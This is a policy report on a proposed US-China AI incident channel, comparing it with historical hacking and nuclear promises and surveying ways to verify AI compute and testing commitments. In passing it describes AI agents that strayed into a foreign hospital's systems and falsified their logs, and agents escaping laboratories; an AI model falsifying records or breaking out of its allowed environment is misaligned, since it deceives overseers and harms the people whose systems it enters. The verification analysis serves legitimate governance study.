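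Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require the big AI companies to report serious incidents. California already has such a system, but it gives developers up to 15 days to report most of the incidents it covers, and the reports go to a state office. The nine days OpenAI took between the start of the Hugging Face attack and its conclusion would have been well within that limit. China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, so the Chinese government would probably learn of an incident from the hospital well before the US government learned of it from the company.

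The two sides must then agree on a threshold for reporting incidents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A low threshold produces too many warnings. If 300 agents a year strayed into foreign systems and three did serious harm, the office receiving the warnings would have to find those three among the 300. A high threshold delays warnings, because officials would have to wait for proof of harm. The governments could partly avoid both problems by sending a short notice whenever an agent touches an essential service abroad and adding details as they learn them.

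Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel is far better suited to accidents, since a government will not announce a deliberate attack. She would send anything that affects nuclear command systems quickly to the two leaders. Triolo suggests that technical staff handle the everyday work, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. This seems better than relying on Bessent and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also have to negotiate tariffs and may be traveling when a message needs to go out.

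The sender of the warning also has to decide how much to reveal. The Chinese office needs to know which addresses the agent used and how to block it, but not how the company trained the agent. Even a brief notice, though, reveals that an American system can get through a certain kind of defence. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

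Codes can prove that a message comes from the right office, but it is much harder to prove that its contents are true. Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Logs would be poor evidence because agents can falsify them, as the agents at Hugging Face did. Washington could make its claim more believable by handing over whatever the hospital needs to lock the agent out, which an attacker would be reluctant to do because it would lose its access.

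The victim's government should also be able to use the channel. A question from Beijing about a server in Virginia would start the search at once, even if the company had not noticed anything. The September statements do not rule this out, and after the Hugging Face incident it looks like the more reliable way to start a search.

### Lines that worked and lines that went unanswered

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the most often cited model. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum that set up a direct teleprinter link. Each was responsible for keeping its own end working and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. Operators tested the line around the clock.

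The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Moscow could see the aircraft but could not tell why they had been sent. An AI warning would serve the same need, but Johnson knew what his pilots were doing, whereas a government may not know what its AI system is doing.

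The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 covered routine encounters between American and Soviet ships, which had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. It required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming their weapons. Officers from the two navies met every year to review recent incidents. The agreement did not end dangerous behaviour, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. But incidents became rarer, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other cooperation stopped.

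Although the agreement was binding, it probably lasted mainly because both navies wanted their ships and crews back, neither had to give up any weapons, and naval officers could discuss a collision without arguing about the rest of the Cold War. The AI dialogue could copy this arrangement by having engineers from both countries review a list of incidents every year. American and Chinese companies would both have to admit some embarrassing failures, as the navies did.

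Washington and Beijing have built similar hotlines, with less success. They linked their presidents in 1998 and their defence ministries in 2008, and their 2015 cyber pledge provided for another hotline. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls for hours. Kurt Campbell, Biden's adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the equipment was working.

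Chinese officers may stay silent because they have no authority to speak until the party leadership has settled on a position. Refusing a call is also a way to show displeasure, as was cancelling several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Chinese officials have long argued that American forces could prevent incidents by staying further from China's coast, so they are wary of arrangements that make close encounters safer.

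This last objection applies less to AI. An agent can escape from a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco, and neither side's safety depends on the other staying out of its waters. The first two problems remain. To deal with them, Beijing could authorise the channel's staff in advance to confirm receipt of messages and pass on technical advice while the leadership decides on a political reply. The two sides could also promise to keep the line open during disputes over chips or Taiwan. Either could easily break this promise, but regular test calls would at least show when one side had stopped answering.

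### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. He argues, according to VOA, that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult for both. He still thinks talks could help the two governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

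Events around the Shenzhen summit support his caution. On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains, including from technology theft and smuggling. China's foreign ministry objected to closed groupings. The next day the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Yet the leaders met three days later and both spoke well of the relationship, so contacts can continue despite some hostility.

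American fear of losing the lead in AI limits what the two countries can discuss. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that staying ahead is also the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use. On this view, even exchanging testing methods is risky, since a good test of what a model cannot do also helps engineers improve it. That worry is reasonable for tests of hacking or weapons research, but it is a weaker argument against the incident channel, because a warning can omit almost everything a competitor would want to know.

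Chan, by contrast, thinks that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes it easier for him to approve talks. If Chan is right, the talks could become harder to sustain as China narrows the gap, even though the danger from both countries' systems would be growing. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

The Chinese scholar Liu Chong proposes that the two countries agree on terms for AI risks without sharing technology. They could define "loss of control", for example, without either revealing how its models work. This is mostly a coordination problem, so it could succeed between rivals. It would also help at the threshold step, where an American official who reports a "loss of control" needs the Chinese reader to understand the term the same way. But some definitions would favour one side. If "incident" included the theft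 of a model, American companies would probably accuse Chinese rivals far more often than the other way round, so Beijing would have good reason to leave theft out. Common terms also would not show whether either government was reporting honestly.

Unofficial talks have done some of the preparatory work for this channel. Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and security since 2019 and have worked on a common glossary. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing issued a statement proposing red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The participants could speak more freely than diplomats because they could not commit their governments, but for the same reason their agreement is weak evidence of what either government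 would accept.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wants the official dialogue to start in a similar way, with each side explaining which risks it sees and what it can do about them at home. That is a modest goal, and officials could also use the first session to work through the hospital case together and find out which office in each capital would answer a call.

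## How rival states kept or broke non-binding promises in other fields

The American and Chinese promises on AI are too recent to have much of a record. Promises about hacking and nuclear weapons are older, so outsiders have had more time to find out whether governments kept them. But a government that did what it had promised may have had other reasons for doing so.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

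On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and President Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The pledge covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (Conventus Law, 2015). It did not cover ordinary spying, so a government could still steal the plans of a fighter jet for its air force, but could not pass them to a company that builds airliners.

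China gave up much more than the United States. When Obama announced the pledge, he said the United States did not engage in commercial cyber espionage, so by his account it had nothing to stop. China would lose a cheap source of foreign technology. In return, it reduced the risk of sanctions, which Obama's officials had been preparing before the visit. He threatened sanctions again while announcing the deal (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

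The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, though neither side could carry out inspections. A high-level dialogue would meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well they responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

A company can often tell that someone has broken into its network. To prove that China had broken the pledge, the United States also had to show that the hackers worked for the Chinese state or had its knowing support, and that they meant to help a business. The security company FireEye found the hackers' purpose especially hard to establish, because stolen navigation technology, for example, could serve an army or a manufacturer.

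FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the main public evidence on what happened next. It covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, these groups broke into 262 networks that FireEye knew of, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

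These monthly counts must include older intrusions that were still active, since four months with 70 new intrusions each would exceed the total of 262. The count would also fall, then, when companies found and removed old intruders. FireEye also saw mainly its own customers' networks and would have missed hackers who had become better at hiding.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking. Xi was also centralising the armed forces' cyber units and punishing officials who used state resources for themselves. FireEye attributes the decline to these reforms, American pressure and public exposure of the hackers. It noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, which may have been meant to avoid embarrassment. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that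 some in the Obama administration took the decline as proof that their approach had worked. The timing suggests that the pressure contributed more to the decline than the pledge did, though the pledge may have helped keep the number of attacks low for a while.

Intrusions continued between September 2015 and June 2016, when FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one American technology company, hackers collected data on navigation software, probably to take it out of the network. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, contrasted the decline in FireEye's chart with the company's list of recent corporate victims. Still, American security executives and government advisers thought China seemed to be keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

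American officials had changed their minds by 2018. That November Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal from at least 45 technology companies. China denied the accusation. Some researchers think the ministry and its contractors had taken over hacking from the army and were harder to catch. If so, that change explains part of the decline after 2014.

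The threat of sanctions behind the pledge had also weakened. Washington imposed tariffs on China in 2018, partly over technology theft, so Beijing had less to gain from continued restraint. Theft may have fallen for two or three years after the pledge, but there is little evidence that the pledge caused the decline.

### Eleven UN norms on hacking

The White House's account of the 2015 summit also referred to a report that a UN group of government experts had finished that July. The experts, from 20 countries including the United States, China and Russia, had agreed by consensus on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. For example, states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. In December, without a vote, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report. In 2021,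 a working group open to every UN member also endorsed the norms.

Some of the norms address coordination problems. For example, a government that reports a flaw in widely used software helps protect its own computers as well as everyone else's. The norm on infrastructure is about restraint. Every government wants its own power grid left alone, but some also want to be able to shut down an enemy's.

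On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and cost companies around the world an estimated 10 billion dollars. An attack on the satellite company Viasat, which Western governments also attributed to Russia, disrupted Ukrainian communications an hour before Russia invaded in February 2022. Russia has denied involvement.

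Other cases are harder to judge because the norm forbids damage, and a government that has only prepared to cause it can say it has kept its promise. The United States says Chinese hackers have gained access to American power, water and transport systems so that China could disrupt them in a crisis, which China denies. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid.

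Victims usually notice a blackout, but finding out who caused it can take months, and no UN body rules on responsibility. Defenders of the UN norms say the norms at least give victims an agreed standard for public blame. In July 2022 a cyberattack shut down many of Albania's online government services. Albania blamed Iran and expelled its diplomats. The White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Iran denied responsibility, but it had not blocked the norms at the UN, so Albania's allies could accuse it of violating an agreed standard as well as harming Albania.

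This helped Albania, although hackers struck its border-control computers within days of the expulsions. Public blame can help allies agree on a response, and a few might not have joined without the norm. It has not deterred Russia in Ukraine. The norms may have prevented some damage, since nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and called off. But the known record gives little reason to think they hold in a serious conflict.

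### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy many of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as nuclear artillery shells. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar Soviet measures, and Boris Yeltsin extended these for Russia in January 1992. The leaders made parallel announcements and signed no joint text. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, describes the initiatives as politically binding and non-verifiable.

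The details come mostly from the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*:

| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **Main promises** | Destroy ground-launched short-range weapons; remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances | Destroy artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines; move naval weapons into central storage |
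| **Stock in 1991** | Nearly 5,000 deployed overseas | Estimates from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 in total |
| **Reported result** | About 2,000 ground-launched weapons destroyed; withdrawals complete in 1992 and destruction in 2003 | Weapons from the other Soviet republics moved to Russia; large cuts claimed, with few details |

NTI estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons from service, more than under any arms control treaty. Bush worried that Moscow might lose control of its arsenal during the Soviet upheaval, and a treaty would have been too slow. Negotiations on START, the treaty on long-range weapons, had taken nine years, and the Soviet Union broke up less than three months after Gorbachev's announcement.

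Both governments also had little reason to cheat. Nuclear artillery had lost much of its purpose after Soviet control of Eastern Europe ended, and the weapons were expensive to guard. Each side gained more from having the other's weapons in secure storage than from keeping its own in the field. Each might have withdrawn some weapons anyway, but Gorbachev replied so quickly, and covered so many of the same types, that Bush's speech very probably influenced him. This is the best evidence among these cases that a non-binding promise changed what a rival did.

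The arrangement had no means of checking the result. States can observe one another without entering foreign territory by using satellites and other methods known as national technical means. These can detect activity at a storage site but cannot count the warheads inside a bunker. High and low estimates of the Soviet stock differed by about 9,700 weapons, nearly twice the number the United States had deployed overseas. In 2007 a Russian general said that Russia had cut its air force's tactical weapons by 50 per cent and those of its missile defence troops by 60 per cent. Without the starting numbers, foreign governments could not tell how many weapons remained.

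The State Department complained in 2005 that Russia had not disclosed whether it had finished destroying its nuclear artillery shells, mines and several other types of tactical weapon. The complaint was missing from the department's 2017 compliance report, but the U.S. State Department (2020) again gave the 1991 initiatives a chapter. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* links Russia's worsening record on arms control to a more hostile relationship since the 2000s. The same link seems plausible for the 1991 promises, because tactical weapons became more useful to Russia as it came to see NATO as a threat again.

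Russia had an estimated 1,480 non-strategic warheads in mid-2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*, so it has evidently removed most of the old stock. In 2005 it announced that all its tactical weapons were on its own territory, but in 2023 Vladimir Putin said that some had gone to Belarus. The United States may also be changing course. Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* mentions reports that the Pentagon is revising its guidance to give such weapons a larger role. Sokov, in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons (TNW)*, calls them the category of nuclear weapons least regulated by arms control. The 1991 announcements do not oblige either government to warn the other before reversing them.

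### Nuclear testing since 1996

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. All three promised to stop, and those promises still matter because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 specified states, and nine have not ratified it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). This case is not pure soft law, however, because the three have signed the treaty and may have an interim duty not to defeat its purpose.

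States had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions by 1996 and have carried out fewer than twelve since. The acknowledged ones since then were all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The nuclear testing moratorium suits the United States particularly well because it conducted more than half of the world's tests, while China is known to have conducted 45. Experts told Losey (2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. China's restraint is harder to explain, since it has more to learn from testing. It may fear that a Chinese test would release Washington and Moscow from their own promises.

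A global network of sensors, run by the treaty's preparatory organisation (CTBTO), makes large nuclear tests very hard to hide. It detects shaking in the ground and sound in the air and oceans, and samples the air for radioactive material. By February 2026, 307 of its planned 337 facilities were certified, according to the CTBTO (2026). It can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six North Korean tests, according to an earlier CTBTO statement (2026). No inspector had to enter North Korea, because the shock waves crossed its borders.

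Smaller tests are much harder to prove. The United States has accused China of carrying out a test on 22 June 2020 near its old site at Lop Nur (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). State Department official Thomas DiNanno said China had concealed its testing through decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its shock waves.

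Decoupling in hard rock makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences. The largest recorded reduction was by a factor of 70, in salt. A 300-tonne explosion in rock could therefore look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. Instruments can sometimes detect signals that weak at a former test site, where they can be compared with signals from earlier explosions, but it is harder to prove that a nuclear weapon caused them.

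The CTBTO found two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, and could not determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, thought the signal it recorded could fit an explosion or an earthquake and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited the CTBTO's first statement as a rebuttal, although that statement had not ruled out a smaller test. On-site inspections might settle such a dispute, but the treaty provides for them only once it is in force.

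The tests that are easiest to hide are also the least useful. The 2012 study found that explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and simple low-yield designs. Explosions of 100 to 1,000 tonnes could help a state improve its weapon designs, but the sensor network should identify those above about 500 tonnes unless the tester weakens the signal, for example by decoupling. A state trying to cheat could not be certain how well decoupling would work, which the study considered a serious technical problem for it.

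The moratorium came under more pressure in October 2025, when Donald Trump said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Both positions are based on reciprocity, which is weak when states act on unverified claims about each other. Trump justified his position by citing foreign tests that nobody had independently confirmed.

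The nuclear test ban had survived as of October 2026. Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that no state was openly violating it. He wants nuclear states to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites to show that they are not carrying out small explosions. By October 2026, the Trump administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

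The United States has also tried to improve remote detection by setting off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The cavity was about 300 metres underground in Nevada, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

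The promises probably explain only part of this restraint. The leading nuclear states can maintain their weapons with computer models and experiments that produce no chain reaction, so they need full tests less than they once did. But because of the promises, the first government to test will clearly take the blame for whatever follows, and that threat is credible for any large explosion because other states would detect it.

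### A binding treaty that the Soviet Union broke in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 helps separate the effect of making a promise legally binding from the effect of checking compliance. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and has been legally binding since 1975, but its members could not agree on inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

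President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, though no treaty required it. The Soviet Union gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention if it could continue its own weapons programme in secret. Around 1973 it began expanding that programme through a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, which produced anthrax and smallpox for military use. Some of its scientists later said they had believed the United States was cheating too.

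Vaccine laboratories and biological weapons laboratories can use much of the same equipment, so satellite images proved little. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat and kept foreign investigators away for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

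The Soviet Union broke its binding promise for most of two decades, while the United States apparently kept a voluntary promise it had made before the treaty existed. American officials had concluded that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might help poorer countries more, but Soviet planners judged the weapons differently.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Type of problem | Detectability of a breach | Gain from cheating | Outcome |
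|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Restraint, mostly by China | Break-ins fairly visible, but state support and commercial purpose hard to prove | High for China | Fewer known intrusions, then renewed theft by 2018, according to the United States |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | Some coordination, but mainly restraint | Damage visible, culprit often disputed | High in a conflict | Repeated attacks on infrastructure |
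| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Close to coordination | Low | Low at first, probably higher for Russia later | Very large withdrawals, but unconfirmed destruction in Russia |
| Test moratoria | Restraint | High for large tests, low for very small ones | Moderate for large tests, small for tiny ones | No acknowledged test by a signatory since 1996 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 (binding) | Restraint | Low | High in Soviet eyes | Large secret Soviet programme |

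Five cases are too few to show how often states keep non-binding promises, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a sweeping claim. The biological weapons case shows that a binding treaty does not guarantee compliance. The 1991 withdrawals show that rivals can make deep cuts without a treaty or inspectors, at least when both want them.

Otherwise, the pattern roughly fits the detection formula. Promises held best where cheating brought little gain or others could see it, and worst where it brought a large gain and was easy to hide or deny. But these conditions tended to occur together, so we cannot separate their effects. None of the cases combined a very large gain from cheating with reliable detection and a firm response, so we cannot tell from them whether better monitoring would be enough to protect a promise that one side badly wants to break.

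The cases are also famous ones, which makes them a poor sample, and secret violations can make promises look more successful than they were. If governments break half their promises and outsiders discover half of the breaches, three-quarters of the promises will appear to have been kept. Before 1989, a cautious researcher might have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, and some of Russia's 1991 promises may be misclassified today.

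### Which of them AI resembles

An AI promise, like the cyber pledge, could easily depend on judging the other side's purpose. If the United States and China agreed not to train models for attacking infrastructure, each would have to judge why the other's companies had trained a model that was good at finding software flaws, because the same model could help defend a hospital or shut it down. The link between company and state would also be hard to establish, especially from abroad.

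The UN norms already apply to AI agents, but the norm against intentional damage does not cover an agent that escapes by accident. The norm against states knowingly letting their territory be used for attacks may be more useful. A government does not break it if it is unaware that an agent on its territory is attacking a foreign hospital, but its claim of ignorance becomes much weaker once the victim's government sends a warning with the relevant evidence. An incident channel for such warnings could therefore make this voluntary norm easier to apply.

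The 1991 withdrawals are an encouraging precedent if both governments come to fear losing control of their own AI systems, as Bush feared that Moscow would lose control of its warheads. Their leaders could then announce matching steps within days. However, the lack of checks would be a bigger problem for AI than it was in 1991, because deleting a model, unlike destroying an artillery shell, may leave the government with a copy elsewhere. Anyone with access to a model can copy it almost for free.

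Like nuclear testing, training frontier AI has so far required large facilities, and limiting it would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. But training doesn't produce shock waves that other states can detect, as a nuclear test does. Better methods also let developers get more from the same compute, so a run small enough to escape notice may become more dangerous each year. Very small nuclear tests have stayed much less useful than large ones, which has helped the moratorium survive imperfect monitoring.

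AI research most resembles biology in its mixture of civilian and military uses. A data centre, like a Soviet vaccine plant, looks the same from outside whatever its use. If each government also assumes that the other is hiding a military programme, as some Soviet scientists did, it may start its own without evidence that the other has one.

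## What it takes to check an AI commitment

The evidence a government needs to check a rival's promise about AI depends on what was promised. The rival might have promised to report serious incidents, to test models before release, or to train no model with more than a set amount of compute.

### Evidence for three promises

A government breaks a promise to report AI incidents by staying silent, so to show a breach, a rival has to find an incident that the government knew about and did not report. Even if the government's reports are accurate, they do not show that it reported everything. Rivals can partly check this by looking at incidents with victims abroad. Suppose foreign hospitals and companies trace 20 intrusions to American AI agents, and the US government had reported 12 of them. It is then reporting about 60 per cent of the incidents that outsiders can see. Rivals can infer little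 from this figure about accidents inside a laboratory, and the eight unreported intrusions do not prove bad faith, because a company may not have noticed them or told the government.

To check a promise to test models, a rival needs to know that someone ran the test, that they ran it on the model the company then released, and that no untested model is in wide use. A published score alone does not establish all this. Companies can easily alter a model after its test. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a model's files, would reveal any change. Anyone can compute it for a model whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) are public. For a model that runs only on a company's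 own servers, an outsider would need access to the servers or trusted equipment inside them.

A state that promises to stay below a compute limit is claiming that no training run anywhere in the country has exceeded it. No single document can prove this. To check it, a rival state needs an account of every chip that could have taken part in a forbidden run and what each was doing.

### Why military software is harder

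Suppose the two governments promise that no AI system will choose targets without human approval. An inspector could examine every circuit board and still not know which programs will run on it later. The same server can run mapping software in the morning and targeting software in the afternoon, and an update can change what a drone does without changing any of its parts.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difficulty by comparing 24 military technologies on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply each technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they come across more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. Nuclear technology has the first problem but not the second, because an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little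 about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI has both problems, which puts it in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control.

They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, since others can observe its effects. That might work for a promise not to attack hospitals, although the victim would learn of a breach only after the damage. It would not help much with a promise that a person will approve targets, because a missile strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

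Their pessimism applies less to very large training runs, which still need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Most verification proposals therefore focus on these runs.

### Four questions and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, set out what a full check would involve. Their goal is to confirm that all large-scale development and deployment of AI follows agreed rules on models, data and code. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Governments or companies would first declare their large data centres and what they used them for. The checking side would then have to answer four questions:

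| Question | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Describe a forbidden training run as something else |
| Does the declared work follow the rules? | Describe a forbidden run accurately and hope nobody notices |
| Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work? | Run a secret project on known chips |
| Are there any undeclared data centres? | Run a secret project on hidden chips |

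A state that wants to cheat needs to evade only one of these checks, so it would choose the weakest. If three of them would each catch a violation 90 per cent of the time, but the search for hidden data centres would work only 20 per cent of the time, the state would build a hidden data centre and have about a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers", each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

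- **Security features in AI chips** record what the chips do.
- **Network taps** copy some of the data that passes between chips.
- **Sensors outside the chips** measure things such as power use.
- **Whistleblower programmes** give staff a safe way to report violations.
- **Interviews** let outsiders question staff, who may contradict each other.
- **National intelligence agencies** look for violations by spying.

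Several layers of verification can catch more violations than one. Three independent layers that each caught 40 per cent of violations would together catch about 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, which seems optimistic for some pairs. For example, a small and loyal staff could defeat both interviews and a whistleblower programme.

The framework works best for the compute limit, and it also covers tests of widely used models. It often doesn't cover incidents, because a single agent that strays into a foreign network may need very little compute. Many military programs are also too small for it to cover.

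Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine three narrower tasks: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not training a very large model, and confirming that a tested model is the real one. For the first, they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because several small sites can now train a model together. They find that most technical methods need years of research, but argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for this. For instance, inspectors could count chips and install cameras until chips can securely report their own location. They assume that both governments badly want an agreement to work, which is not yet true of Washington and Beijing.

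### From public reports to inspectors

The main methods are listed here from least to most intrusive. The readiness ratings are Ansari's, except the one on staff, which follows Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Declared models, tests and incidents | Anything left out | Only what the reporting side chooses | Usable now |
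| Satellite and energy data | Large sites and heavy power use | Which program is running; well-hidden sites | Location and size of sites | Usable now for rough detection |
| Chip records | Missing or diverted chips | What the chips are doing | Who owns how many chips, and where | Near-term |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | False declarations and secret projects | Projects known to only a few loyal people | Potentially anything the staff know | Usable at short notice, but of uncertain reliability |
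| Monitoring devices | Secret work on known chips | Chips without a device; small runs | Potentially code, data and weights | Needs research |
| Inspectors | Chip numbers, cabling and tampering | Programs; changes between visits | Layout, security and nearby equipment | Usable now |

Ansari based these ratings on published research and did not survey experts, so chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along than the ratings suggest. The order is also debatable, since a government worried about its citizens' loyalty may find a foreigner's private interview with an engineer more intrusive than a power meter.

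Public reporting takes little effort, but outsiders can rarely check it. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to confirm the compute figures that companies report. Outsiders can also question a public AI product directly. Baker and colleagues point out that this does not reveal systems the company keeps private, and that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and change the answers.

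**Satellites and energy data** can reveal a large data centre by its heat or electricity use, but a climate simulation may use as much power as an AI training run. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms. Programs that also use readings from inside a data centre have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to fool them. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs flagged could be false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 computing jobs were training runs, and the program was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag 9 or 10 training runs and about 50 other jobs.

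**Chip records** would identify each advanced chip and track it from factory to disposal. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories made such chips in 2023, although many chips already sold would be hard to trace. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. A chip can delay its answer to seem further away, but it cannot seem closer. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine answer for it, so Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main problem.

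**Whistleblowers and interviews** are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. If 300 people know of a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. With 30 people, it is 26 per cent. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because colleagues share loyalties and a fear of punishment. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a very large staff, yet they kept it secret for well over a decade.

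Baker and colleagues try to give staff a safe way to report what they know, which Soviet scientists lacked. The inspected government would have to send relevant staff regularly to a building that the inspecting side secures. All visits would be the same length so that nobody could tell who had talked. Staff could use a screen hidden from both governments to compare their employer's declarations with what they knew. A state could still confine a secret project to a few trusted people, which will become easier as AI systems take over more of the work.

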